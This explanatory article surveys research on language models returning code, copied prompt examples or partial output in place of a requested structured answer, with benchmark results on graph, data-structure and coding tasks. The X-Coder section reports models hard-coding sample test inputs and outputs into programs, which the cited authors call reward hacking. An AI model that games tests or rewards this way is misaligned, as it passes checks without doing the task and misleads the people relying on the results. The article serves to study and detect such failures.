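# Code or examples in place of the answer: output bias in language models on structured reasoning tasks, and how to detect it

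## What counts as returning the wrong kind of answer?

People often ask large language models for a specific structured answer, such as a filled-in timetable, a delivery route, or a list of moves that solves a puzzle. Sometimes the model instead writes a program that would work out the answer, repeats the example in the prompt, or gives the first few moves and leaves the rest to the reader. One name for this is "output bias". The term has no single accepted definition, and the evidence is scattered across work on code use, prompt examples, long outputs and benchmark scoring.

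### Six replies to one small task

One example task is to colour a five-vertex cycle, a graph whose five points, or vertices, are connected in a ring: A to B, B to C, C to D, D to E, and E back to A. Each vertex must get one of three colours, numbered 1 to 3, and no two connected vertices can share a colour. Of the 243 possible colourings, 30 are legal. The prompt asks for a single line with one colour per vertex, and shows the format with a sample answer for a smaller graph, a triangle: A=1, B=2, C=3.

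The *requested object* is the specific result a task requires, in this case a legal colouring of all five vertices. The *output contract* is the part of the prompt that specifies what kind of object to return and in what form. Here are six replies a model might give.

| Reply | What it is |
|---|---|
| A=1, B=2, C=1, D=2, E=3 | The requested object, correct |
| A=1, B=2, C=1, D=2, E=1 | A wrong object: E and A clash |
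| A backtracking function that nobody has run | Code-for-answer |
| A=1, B=2, C=3 | Example-for-answer |
| "A=1, B=2, and continue in the same way" | Partial output |
| A paragraph of prose that gives A and C colour 1, B and D colour 2, and E colour 3 | A correct colouring in the wrong wrapper |

The colouring that ends in E=1 is a reasoning error because it is the right kind of answer but contains a mistake. The prose paragraph is only a formatting error because it gives a legal colouring.

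A *substitution* is a reply of a different kind from the requested object, whether or not the reply is correct in itself. The function and the copied triangle are both substitutions. In *code-for-answer*, the model returns an unexecuted program or algorithm instead of its result. In *example-for-answer*, it returns the prompt's sample or a generic one instead of the result for the actual input. *Partial output* begins the requested object but doesn't complete it. It is not quite a substitution, because A=1 and B=2 are the right kind of answer but incomplete.

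The phrase "whether or not it is correct in itself" matters most for code. A standard backtracking function tries colour 1, then 2, then 3 at each vertex, and steps back whenever it gets stuck. On this ring it would return 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, which is the correct line in the table. So the only step missing from the reply may be running the program, and whether the model could have done that depends on the set-up. If it has a *code interpreter*, a tool that runs the code a model writes and passes the result back, writing a function is a sensible first move. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) compared working in text alone with writing and running code, on graphs of 81 to 120 vertices. One task was to give the weight of the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every vertex.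 OpenAI's GPT-5 mini got at least one of its several attempts right on 3.3% of the problems in text alone, and on 100% when it could write and run code.

The line A=1, B=2, C=3 matches the sample triangle, but it is also a legal start on the five-vertex ring (D=1, E=2 would finish it). A reader who has only that line can't tell whether the model copied the sample or stopped early. Changing the sample to A=3, B=1, C=2 and asking again would help distinguish the two.

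The missing part of a partial output isn't always the easy part. Anyone who follows the instruction "Continue in the same way" and keeps alternating 1 and 2 arrives at E=1 and the clash. Partial output also differs from *truncation*, where a token limit or the test software cuts the text off before the model has ended it. A *token limit* caps how many tokens (words and pieces of words) a model may generate in one reply. It matters especially for *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out long working before a final answer, because the working can use up the available tokens. Zhang and colleagues set their limit at 32,768 tokens.

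### One score, five causes

A benchmark is a standard set of test problems, and its software usually grades a reply in two steps. First, an *extractor*, which is either a rule or a second model, finds the final answer in the reply. The software then compares that answer with a stored one, or passes it to a *verifier*, a program that checks whether the answer satisfies the task's constraints. The ring needs a verifier because comparing answers with a stored 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 would reject the other 29 legal colourings.

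Asking for the whole object also prevents some lucky guesses from being marked correct. *GraphArena* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of ten graph problems, includes an example in which the model had to find the largest clique, a group in which everyone connects to everyone else. The largest clique had four members. Meta's Llama 3 8B named four people who did not form a clique, and a scorer that checked only the size would have marked the reply correct.

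Contracts can be explicit. In *AlgBench*, a set of more than 3,000 algorithm problems, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) told models not to use code execution, to show their thinking, and to finish with the words "Final answer" and a bracketed list of numbers. Under an equally strict contract for the ring, the correct line scores one and the other five replies score zero, provided the extractor works correctly, which it doesn't always.

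Those five zeros have different causes. Running the code would fix the reply that gave a function, and a different sample might fix the copied triangle. A more lenient extractor would recover the answer from the prose paragraph. A higher token limit would not help the partial output, because the model ended it by itself. Only the reply with E=1 is direct evidence that the model coloured the graph wrongly. Two models could therefore both score 50%, one because half its colourings clash and the other because half its replies are programs that nobody ran.

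Peng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphInfer-Bench*, found something like this in real scores. One task was to sort patents into 19 narrow classes, each with an official code. Six systems that kept their language model fixed and trained only a small component to feed it the graph scored about 4 to 6%, where chance is 5.3%. These systems were writing ordinary phrases such as "Cryptographic protocols" instead of the coded labels. Three models fine-tuned on the same data produced the coded form more than 99.5% of the time, but still scored only 35 to 45%. So the classes are hard to tell apart, and the six systems also failed to answer in the required vocabulary. Their scores alone don't show how much each problem contributed.

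### What published error categories count

Several research groups have sorted model errors into types, and a few of these types resemble those in the table. But the groups had other purposes, and they mostly put substitutions in the same category as other errors.

GraphArena separates absent answers from wrong ones. Tang and colleagues extract the proposed object, then check whether it meets the basic requirements and whether it is the best possible. Each reply gets one of four labels: correct, suboptimal, hallucinatory (well formed but against the rules) or missing (the extractor found no valid object). Graph colouring isn't among their tasks, but the same steps are easy to apply to the ring. The unrun function would count as missing, as would the correct colouring in prose if the extractor were strict. The copied triangle would probably be extracted but fail the requirements check, so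 it would be labelled hallucinatory, just like an ordinary clash between E and A. The scheme therefore separates absent answers from wrong ones reasonably well, but it doesn't distinguish between kinds of substitution.

Tang and colleagues put missing replies at under 1% in most cases and leave them out of their main measures. But in their averages for the bigger graphs in the NP-complete set (problems with no known fast exact method), Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B gave feasible answers 21.4% of the time and hallucinatory ones 42.1%. If the four labels cover every reply, the remaining 36.5% were missing. The same subtraction for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaves 1.1%. Qwen's missing replies could be programs, refusals or badly formatted answers, and the label doesn't distinguish between them.

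AlgBench has a category with a promising name, "Final Answer Construction Error". Sun and colleagues use it where the model executes the algorithm soundly but fails to format, index or construct the final output correctly. A list with its numbering off by one fits that description as well as a missing list does. Two neighbouring categories also look relevant:

- "Brute-force Substitution" is a swap of method. The model tries every possibility when the prompt asked for a particular algorithm, and it can still return the right kind of object.
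- "Execution Unwillingness" covers a model that explicitly refuses to carry out the detailed steps. This seems the likeliest home for a reply that describes a procedure and stops there.

These categories don't give a substitution rate, the fraction of replies that lacked the requested object. Sun and colleagues labelled only replies with wrong final answers. One model grouped the text of each reply into sections, and OpenAI's o3 gave each section one or more error types. The resulting shares therefore describe how errors are distributed through the working.

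The graph-algorithm study by Zhang and colleagues, published in February 2026, includes an "Output Quality Error", defined as a correct answer with low-quality output. Its only subtype is redundancy. This is nearly the opposite of substitution, since the answer is present but surrounded by unnecessary text. The definition is also hard to reconcile with the procedure, because Zhang and colleagues selected replies for labelling from those with incorrect final answers. They report a redundancy figure of 37.7% for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on search-type problems, but this measures bloated working rather than substitution.

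The closest published category to example-for-answer is what Peng and colleagues call "Unfilled Template". The task was to find the node, or vertex, that didn't belong in a graph, and the prompt showed the answer format with a blank choice, "outlier" or "not outlier", beside each node. A system called LLaGA copied this template with the choices still blank in 11% of its predictions. Peng and colleagues treated these as non-answers, which they included in the total but never counted as correct. They saw the pattern only in LLaGA, one of the systems that keep the language model fixed, so the 11% is a poor estimate of how often general-purpose chatbots would do this. LLaGA also copied an empty template, whereas the triangle in the ring task is a completed example.

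Another system in the same study, InstructGLM, output "Node 1" in 63% of its predictions on this task, regardless of the input. This case is difficult for any definition because "Node 1" is the right kind of object. Each reply on its own is just a wrong answer, and you can see that it is a stock reply only by comparing many inputs.

A model can also return a wrong object after reasoning correctly. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025), a study of models working out by hand what a program does, has a category called "Misreporting Final Output", in which the model follows the steps correctly and then reports a different result. In the ring task, this would be a model that settles on E=3 in its working and writes E=1 on the last line. Models can also refuse to answer. *Evaluating the Systematic Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models through Graph Coloring* (2025) tested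 models on larger relatives of the ring problem, and in very rare cases Llama 3.1 405B declined to give a definite answer, usually on the grounds that the problem was too complex. A refusal, like an unrun program, doesn't supply the requested object, but readers are unlikely to mistake a refusal for an answer.

Whether an output is the wrong kind of answer depends on what was requested, so a model can also err by returning data in place of code. *What It Wants Me To Say* (2023) studied non-professional programmers using a code-generating model, which was supposed to return a program. One of its twelve failure types is "raw data output", in which the model made up values instead of writing code to calculate them. The study classifies this as a logic failure, along with partial answers, even though it has a separate group for output failures such as extra or missing columns.

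*CS-Agent* (Hua, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) asked four models to find the densely connected group around a given vertex, and formally defined "output bias" as replying with solution steps or code in place of the group. GPT-3.5-turbo did this in roughly half its replies when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and gave no example. The definition covers code given in place of an answer but doesn't mention copied examples or partial outputs, and it comes from a single kind of task and from models that are now several generations old. "Format bias" in *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) refers instead to performance that changes with the format the prompt demands. The word "bias" also suggests a cause, such as a leaning towards code, which a reply can't establish by itself, whereas "substitution" describes only the reply.

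## When do models write code instead of giving the result?

A reply is code-for-answer when a model writes code instead of giving the result, even though no interpreter will run the code and the required output format isn't code. Code is a good reply on the ChatGPT website, where an interpreter will run it, or in a Tower of Hanoi test that required a function instead of a list of moves.

Hua and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo gave code instead of the result in roughly half of its replies under one prompt. None of the studies below repeats that count for a current frontier model, but one tests whether a model that can write the right program can also produce its result, which matters to a reader who receives an unrun function.

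### A correct program without its result

*Can LLMs Reason Structurally?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced DSR-Bench, a set of 4,140 problems on 20 data structures, which are standard ways for a program to organise data. One is the queue, where items join at the back and leave from the front. The prompt contains these rules, an empty queue and a list of operations, such as adding 49, adding 85 and removing an item, and the model must give the final queue. In other problems, it must give the contents of a tree after several insertions, or the order in which a search visits the points of a graph. A reply scores 1 if its final answer matches the single correct answer, and 0 otherwise.

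The main benchmark allows no interpreter, and its software forces replies into a fixed format, which leaves little room for a stray program. So He and colleagues ran a separate test of code on six models from 2024 and 2025. It covered seven kinds of problem: arrays, queues, hashmaps (tables of keys and values), heaps (trees that keep the top-priority item at the root), word graphs (which store a list of words compactly by sharing their common parts), graphs of points in space, and a graph search told as a story about a starship. They compared four prompts:

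- *Default* asks for the answer and doesn't mention code.
- *CodeMaybe* lets the model write code if it wants to. It must then work out for itself what the code would output, and return that.
- *CodeEnforce* is the same, except that the model has to write code.
- *CodeOnly* asks for a Python function and nothing else, and an interpreter runs it.

Under the first three prompts the requested object is the same and the model has to do all the execution in its own text. These are the average scores:

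| Model | Default | CodeMaybe | CodeEnforce | CodeOnly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| o4-mini | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.87 |

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 shows the widest gap between writing a correct program and tracing it. Its programs gave the right answer 95% of the time when an interpreter ran them, but when the model had to write a program and trace it itself, it did no better than when it wrote no program. On hashmaps it scored 0.19 by default, 0.09 under CodeEnforce and 1.00 under CodeOnly. Long inputs don't explain this, because the default scores match those He and colleagues report for their shortest problems, which have five to ten items or operations.

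A correct program therefore shows that a model can describe a procedure, but not whether it can carry the procedure out. If someone asks GPT-4.1 for a final hashmap and gets an unrun function, the function probably works, but it gives them little reason to think the model could have supplied the hashmap. It would be a mistake to mark such a reply as solved or to treat it as evidence that the model misunderstood the task.

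He and colleagues conclude that models cannot reason over the code they generate, which is somewhat stronger than the table supports. The models wrote their CodeOnly and CodeEnforce programs in separate replies, so a wrong CodeEnforce answer didn't necessarily follow a correct program. When He and colleagues read the replies, they found some wrong answers that did follow correct programs, with slips such as backtracking wrongly in a graph search. They also found incorrect programs. For example, some programs for the word graphs merged two branches only if they were the same object in memory, when the rule was to merge branches with the same structure.

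Scores on individual structures also changed much more than the averages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.55 both by default and under CodeMaybe, but with the option of writing code its score rose from 0.19 to 0.77 on graphs of points in space and fell from 0.58 to 0.17 on hashmaps. OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 0.44 to 0.73 on heaps with optional, unexecuted code, but scored 0.53 when an interpreter ran its programs. So writing a program that is never run sometimes helps a model organise its work and sometimes hinders it, and the two effects roughly cancel out over these seven structures.

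Executing the code doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.98 with executed code on graphs of points in space, but 0.20 on word graphs and 0.10 on the starship story. For the story, models tended to write programs that matched fixed phrasings. Such a program might find the connection in "A tunnel links A and B" but miss it in a sentence about couriers who often use the tunnel.

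The interpreter did help in one small comparison. He et al. gave o4-mini the word graph problems with the CodeMaybe prompt on the ChatGPT website. The model wrote and ran code for 20 of the 30 problems and scored 0.70, compared with 0.46 for the same prompt without an interpreter.

### Direct answers where the prompt asked for a program

The two Gemini models gain almost nothing from CodeOnly in the table, mainly because they often ignored the instruction to output only code and returned the final answer instead. This is the reverse of code-for-answer, in which a model writes code when asked for the result.

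Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote a program for only 1% of the array problems, so its array score fell from 1.00 in the default setting to 0.01. It wrote a program for 67% of the hashmap problems, and 93% of those programs were right, so it scored 0.62. Averaged over the seven structures, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote code in about 51% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in about 68%. He et al. say that the Gemini models do about as well as the others when they write code, though only 42% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's heap programs were right.

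Flash skipped the program even on some problems it couldn't reliably answer directly. It wrote code for only 1% of the word graphs, where its direct answers were mostly wrong. Problem difficulty could explain its choices on the arrays and on the starship story, where it wrote code every time.

A reply can also contain a program that only prints an answer the model has already worked out. For the ring, this could be a one-line script that prints 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, a legal colouring that the model must have found before it wrote the script. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) looked for scripts like this in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*. They gave scheduling, logic-grid and block-stacking problems to three reasoning models whose full working is open to inspection (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B). They told the models to write a program that would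 solve each problem, without solving it in their reasoning. The same measurement isn't possible on closed models like GPT-5, Gemini and Claude, because users see no more than a summary of the working. Another language model labelled the working and the programs, and a human checker who could see its evidence agreed with 38 of 40 program labels.

The models mostly solved the problems anyway. In 85% of the 2,000 replies the working tried out or ruled out values for the unknowns, and in 77% it reached a complete answer. Usually the program then ignored this and computed the answer afresh. Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 took something from the working:

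- 47 were hard-coded, meaning that they printed an answer they hadn't computed.
- 88 computed an answer but had some of its decisions written into them, such as the order in which to meet a group of friends.
- 28 searched in an order, or with a goal, that led them to the answer in the working.

Hard-coding was rare overall, at 2.6% of running programs, but GPT-OSS produced 40 of the 47 hard-coded programs on a single set of 100 problems, which asked for Python programs that plan meetings with friends around a city. The average over all runs would therefore poorly predict how often hard-coding occurs on that set, and results from that set would not generalize well to other tasks.

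Checking only a program's output doesn't show whether the program is hard-coded or independent. All 26 hard-coded programs with a correct answer passed. When the working was wrong, none of the 19 hard-coded programs gave a correct answer, whereas 32% of the 84 independent programs did.

Amonkar and colleagues then tried to prevent hard-coding. Two differently worded warnings in the prompt cut the number of GPT-OSS's hard-coded meeting programs from 40 to 0 and 1. The warnings worked less well against programs with only some decisions written in, which went from 11 to 15 under one wording and to 7 under the other. Hiding the data worked better. They replaced the people, times and places with placeholder names and gave the real values to the program only when it ran, so the model couldn't print an answer that depended on them. The models wrote 97% less text working out solutions, and accuracy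 did not fall. On GPT-OSS's meeting programs, it rose from 66% to 82%. The method needs problems whose values can be separated cleanly from their structure, and Amonkar and colleagues used it on two of their four datasets.

### How models chose between code and text

A model with a code interpreter doesn't always use it. *Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues, 2025) studied when models use code and when they reason in text, though the models it tested are now old. One task was multiplication, made harder by adding digits. With OpenAI's interpreter available, GPT-4o used text for small numbers and code for very large ones, and got both right. It made errors on numbers in between, where it often used text even though the problems were too hard to solve that way.

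The smaller GPT-4o mini and the older GPT-3.5 switched to code as soon as the numbers became slightly awkward, and answered every multiplication correctly. GPT-4o also did worse than both in Game 24, which asks for an expression that combines given integers to make 24. It always answered in text, while the other two mostly wrote code. This is *inverse scaling*, where a larger model does worse than a smaller one. Chen and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence in the larger model. They may be right, but their evidence is mostly the models' choices between code and text.

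Telling the models to use code didn't work well. When "Use code to answer the following question" was added to the prompt, they always did so, but their Game 24 scores were about as low as with text, or lower. Much of the code was ordinary reasoning in Python syntax. A program can solve the puzzle by trying all the combinations, but these programs calculated and checked particular values without searching efficiently, much as a person might on paper. GPT-4o mini scored lower than the older GPT-3.5 on Game 24 because it wrote more code of this kind.

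No single method of steering models between code and text was best across 14 tasks and six models. Some tasks are hard to program. In robot planning and block stacking, the code has to check constraints, optimise and simulate the moves, and the models made mistakes in this process. In one box-lifting problem, the program entered an infinite loop, while a text answer was partly right. For questions about dates, Chen and colleagues argue that writing code limits the reasoning a model can do.

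When a model returned a program as its final answer, Chen and colleagues extracted the program, ran it for up to 30 seconds and graded the output. The same reply in a chat window with no interpreter would be code-for-answer. "Code" in their results therefore includes replies that would count as missing answers on other benchmarks.

Later, *CodeSteer* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to guide a larger one over several turns on when to write code and when to reason in text. The training data included 12,000 multi-turn examples of guidance. On 37 symbolic tasks, this guidance raised GPT-4o's average score from 53.3 to 86.4, above the 82.7 of OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The small model's training covered 28 of the 37 tasks, so the average mostly reflects familiar tasks. The gain still suggests that much of GPT-4o's earlier failure on these tasks came from how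 it used code and text, since *CodeSteer* did not change GPT-4o itself.

CodeAdapt gets a similar effect without training the model. Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks*, let an ordinary model alternate between text and executed code for up to ten steps. They also gave it two worked examples chosen from its own solutions. The model attempted each of five training problems six times. The software kept the three best attempts at each problem, tested each one as an example for the other four problems, and put the two that helped most in the prompt. This favors solutions that teach something general over ones that may be correct only by luck.

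With this method, three of four ordinary models beat the matching reasoning model on average over eight tasks. DeepSeek V3 rose from 39.6 to 67.2, while DeepSeek R1, the reasoning model built on it, scored 54.7. R1 still kept a large lead over V3 on competition mathematics, 70.6 to 40.0. Giving a model an interpreter can make it worse until examples show it how to use code on the task. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle similar to Game 24, V3 scored 22.1 alone, 12.6 with an interpreter, and 71.6 with an interpreter and the chosen examples. Alibaba's Qwen 3 30B fell from 94.7 to 37.9 with the interpreter, and the examples brought it back only to 87.4.

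### Where the code habit comes from

Some models write code they can't run, even when the prompt doesn't mention code. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) measured this on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model specialised in mathematics, wrote Python in 65% of its responses, although it had no interpreter. In a typical response, it wrote a program to find the distance between two points, then gave the program's "output" as 10.816653826391969. It had generated those digits without running the program, and they were correct. It finished with the exact answer, 3√13.

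In these responses the model writes code but goes on to state a result, so they aren't cases of code in place of the answer. Shao and colleagues counted any response that contained the word "python". Their count shows how readily a model turns to code it can't run, but not how often it would stop at the code without giving a result.

| Model | Responses with Python | Accuracy with Python | Accuracy without |
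|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% |

(The paper gives the 28.0% as 35.0% in one place, but only 28.0% fits the model's overall accuracy of 49.4%.)

Four other models, including two from Meta's Llama family, never wrote code on these problems. The most informative comparison is between one of the four, OLMo2-7B, and OLMo2-7B-SFT, which is the same model after further training on examples of instructions and responses. OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98% of its responses, which is good evidence that training examples can make a model write code. Writing code didn't help, since OLMo2-7B-SFT was right in 21% of its responses with Python and 40% of those without, though the second figure is based on only about ten responses.

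The evidence is less direct for the Qwen mathematics models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when Shao and colleagues changed the numbers in familiar problems, but it stopped using code when they rewrote the problems around a different story. Shao and colleagues conjecture that the model's original training data included many worked solutions with code.

Reinforcement learning can then strengthen the habit. Shao and colleagues studied a version in which a model attempts problems and software rewards correct final answers. When they replaced these rewards with useless ones, including coin flips, Python use still rose. With coin flips, it reached as much as 95.6%, and accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 with rewards for correct answers. With rewards for correct answers, Python use also rose sharply at first, but then fell as the model's reasoning in plain language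 improved. After 150 training steps, the model used Python on 237 of the 500 problems, down from 325 before training.

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random, coin-flip rewards to clipping in GRPO, the training algorithm. GRPO scores each attempt against the average for a group of attempts at the same problem, so random rewards alone should not push the model in any particular direction. Clipping limits how far one update can change the probability of each token, and they calculate that this biases the model towards whatever it was already likely to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B was Python. When they removed clipping, Python use no longer rose in the same way, and accuracy went up or down by chance from run to run. The original version of the paper left the mechanism open, but the February 2026 revision makes this bias its main explanation.

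Other researchers dispute why accuracy rose. *Checking the Checkers*, a 2026 review, describes two rival explanations and leaves the question open. One is that the test problems were already in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The other is that strong models improve under almost any reward, and that the clipping bias is too small to matter.

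Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, argue against leaked test problems as the cause. They found that random rewards also raised the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B's score from 27.2 to 53.6 on a set of logic problems that showed no sign of leakage, and they think the effect depends on whether the model is already good at the task. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) says only that the problems used in its training runs don't overlap with Qwen's known training sources, which doesn't rule out leaked test problems.

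The prompt may also account for part of the effect. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that random-reward training on strings of random tokens had sharply different outcomes depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem accompanied the strings. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related criticism of several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, arguing that gains from reinforcement learning should at least exceed those from ordinary prompting. Shao and colleagues' own results lend this some support. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B start each response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15.0 points without any training. The same opening lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 21.6 points.

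These disputes are about accuracy. The rise in Python use is easier to produce deliberately. In another experiment, Shao and colleagues rewarded responses only for containing the word "python". After 20 training steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in more than 99% of its answers.

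## When do models return or imitate the example they were shown?

Prompts often include a sample answer to show the format, and the sample can affect the reply in three ways. In the ring-colouring task, the sample was a triangle coloured A=1, B=2, C=3. A model might copy it verbatim and return only three colours for a five-vertex ring. It might colour the whole ring but be biased towards the sample's colours, for instance by starting with 1, 2, 3 more often than it otherwise would. Or it might take a method from the sample, such as counting through the colours in order. Counting gives a legal colouring of a five-vertex ring (1, 2, 3, 1, 2) but not of a seven-vertex ring (1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 1), where the first and last vertices are neighbours and have the same colour.

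Only a verbatim copy counts as returning the example in place of the answer. A model that leans towards the example or borrows a bad method from it still returns the right kind of answer, so its mistakes look like ordinary reasoning errors. Usually, the example's influence becomes visible only when someone compares replies to prompts with and without it.

### Copied answers

*Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning* (Ali, Wolf and Titov, 2024) studies copying in prompts that give several inputs with their answers and leave the model to infer the pattern. One prompt pairs New York with 2 and Lyon with 1, then gives Florida. The pattern is the number of vowels, so the answer is 3. Ali and colleagues count a reply as copying if it is wrong and matches one of the answers in the prompt, so 1 and 2 would both count.

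This definition is easy to apply, but it counts some coincidental matches as copies. Most words have only a few vowels, so a model that miscounts them will often give a number that appears in the prompt. A match is stronger evidence of copying when the answers are words. Ali and colleagues gave three models (GPT2-Small, Bloom-560M and OPT-1.3B) tasks such as turning a singular noun into a plural. A model is unlikely to return the plural of a different noun from the prompt by chance, and most of the errors on these tasks were copies. All three models were already small and old in 2024, so the result is a poor guide to how often current models copy.

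Ali and colleagues propose that the same small group of neurons, the individual units of the network, makes a model more likely to copy across many different tasks. To find these neurons, they collected vowel-counting prompts on which the model had copied an answer and applied a method called Integrated Gradients. The method raises each neuron's value from zero to its normal level in 20 steps and adds up the effect on the gap between the probability of the copied answers and that of the correct one. Ali and colleagues attributed the copying to the neurons with the largest totals and set those neurons to zero. They tried this with between 1% and 10% of the neurons in each layer and kept the setting that gave the best accuracy on a separate set of vowel-counting prompts.

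The pruned models also did better on other tasks, such as changing verb tenses and naming a country's capital. This is the best evidence for a shared mechanism, since vowel counting has little in common with geography. It isn't conclusive, because Ali and colleagues chose the final setting for accuracy, not for how much it reduced copying, so some of the neurons they removed may have lowered accuracy for other reasons.

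Small models also repeat parts of the input when asked for a general rule. In *SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025), models read car-by-car descriptions of trains labelled eastbound or westbound and had to write a rule that separates the two groups, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a long car". The rule has to use variables, which can stand for any train or car. Some models instead named a particular item from the prompt, as in "eastbound(T) :- car1", which roughly means "a train is eastbound if car1".

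Helff and colleagues call this "failure of abstraction" and associate it with small models such as Llama-3.2-1B. They think these models can't separate the example data from the rule, and simply continue the prompt. This is plausible because Llama-3.2-1B solved none of the tasks, even at the easiest levels. But 93% of its rules had valid syntax and would have passed a check on format alone.

The failure was rare across the models that Helff and colleagues tested. About 1% of replies named a particular item in the head of the rule (the part before the "if"), and none of those replies were correct. This count probably misses some cases, because the named item in the car1 example comes after the "if".

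### Programs that work only for the sample

When asked for a program, a model can copy the example less obviously, by writing code that handles only that example. Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024) named this "prompt-biased code" in *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, which examined 333 faulty functions from three early code models, Codex, CodeGen and PanGu-Coder. One prompt was for a function that takes the corners of any polygon and returns each corner with its two neighbours. The prompt's example was a four-cornered shape, ABCD. Codex wrote out the four groups one by one, so its function works for ABCD but returns four groups for a pentagon, which needs five.

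Tambon and colleagues examined only faulty functions and could give one function several bug labels. Prompt-biased code accounted for 6.5% of the labels, ranging from 3.6% for PanGu-Coder to 8.1% for CodeGen, so these figures are not rates for all the code the models wrote. The category also includes code that relied too heavily on particular words in the prompt.

A more recent count comes from programming contests, where each problem includes a sample input and output, and hidden tests decide whether a program is correct. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *X-Coder*, trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on contest problems that other models had written. They inspected 700 replies to 175 real problems. In 56 replies (8.0%), the model had written the sample's inputs and outputs into the program. Four more replies printed a constant or a similar guess. Of these 60 programs, 59 failed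 every hidden test, and the other also contained a correct general algorithm.

These programs print answers supplied in the prompt, whereas GPT-OSS's hard-coded meeting programs print answers the model worked out itself. They are therefore cases of a model returning the example in place of the answer, written as code.

Hard-coded programs and constant guesses make up 8% of all replies but 44% of failures (59 of 134), based on Wu and colleagues' count of 566 passing replies. That count implies a pass rate of 81%, while their best model scores 63.4% on the same benchmark, so "passing" may have a looser meaning here.

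Wu and colleagues describe the behaviour as reward hacking, which means earning reward in training without doing the intended task. Their training rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed, so a program that handled only the sample could earn some reward if the tests included the sample. One reply they show suggests another cause. The model had nearly used up its context window, the total amount of text it can work with at once, and had just abandoned an approach. It wrote, "Given the time, we output the following solution in Python for the sample." It then began to recall what it called an accepted solution from a contest, but ran out of space before finishing. Falling back on the sample when stuck is a different problem from learning the trick in training, and the count of 56 doesn't distinguish between them.

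### A pull towards the sample answer

Polish medical exams are multiple choice, with options from A to E. An earlier benchmark built on these exams used a prompt that listed the five letters and ended with a sample of the answer format, "Correct answer is B". In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) checked whether this affected the answers. They compared the official answer key with the letters chosen by Qwen models, GPT-5 mini and two Polish model families, Bielik and PLLuM. The models favoured the letter in the sample, and the order of the letters in the prompt also seemed to influence their choices.

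Lasik and colleagues then wrote a new prompt with no sample answer and no list of letters. They combined it with *constrained generation*, in which the software allows the model to produce only certain tokens, in this case the option letters. They ran both set-ups on 21 models and seven groups of exams, two of them in English. Average accuracy rose for 18 of the 21 models, and the median change was a gain of 5.3 points. These are seven of the models:

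| Model | Old prompt (%) | New set-up (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron3-70B | 16.8 | 55.8 | +38.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.9 | 63.1 | +20.2 |
| PLLuM-70B-Inst | 39.4 | 57.1 | +17.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 44.5 | 53.3 | +8.9 |
| Bielik-11B | 55.0 | 55.8 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 75.8 | 75.1 | -0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.3 | 41.8 | -1.4 |

The change altered a ranking. Bielik-11B scored well above PLLuM-70B with the old prompt but slightly below it with the new one. The scores of the three models that did best with the new prompt changed by at most 1.2 points.

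Some of these gains are too large to be explained by a pull towards B alone. A model that answered B every time would score around 20%, but under the old prompt Qwen3.5-9B scored 2.4% and 1.1% on the two groups of English exams, and Meditron3-70B scored 2.6% and 1.2%. Scores that far below chance suggest that the software couldn't find a usable letter in most of the replies. The English exams account for nearly all of Qwen3.5-9B's improvement, and its average gain on the Polish exams was only about 2 points. Meditron3-70B's results are harder to interpret. It scored between 15% and 32% on the Polish exams under the old prompt, which could come from a strong preference for B, unreadable replies, or both.

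The new set-up removed the sample, removed the list of letters and constrained the output all at once, so the accuracy figures can't show how much each change contributed. A test that changed only the sample letter, say from B to D, would isolate that letter's effect on the model's answers.

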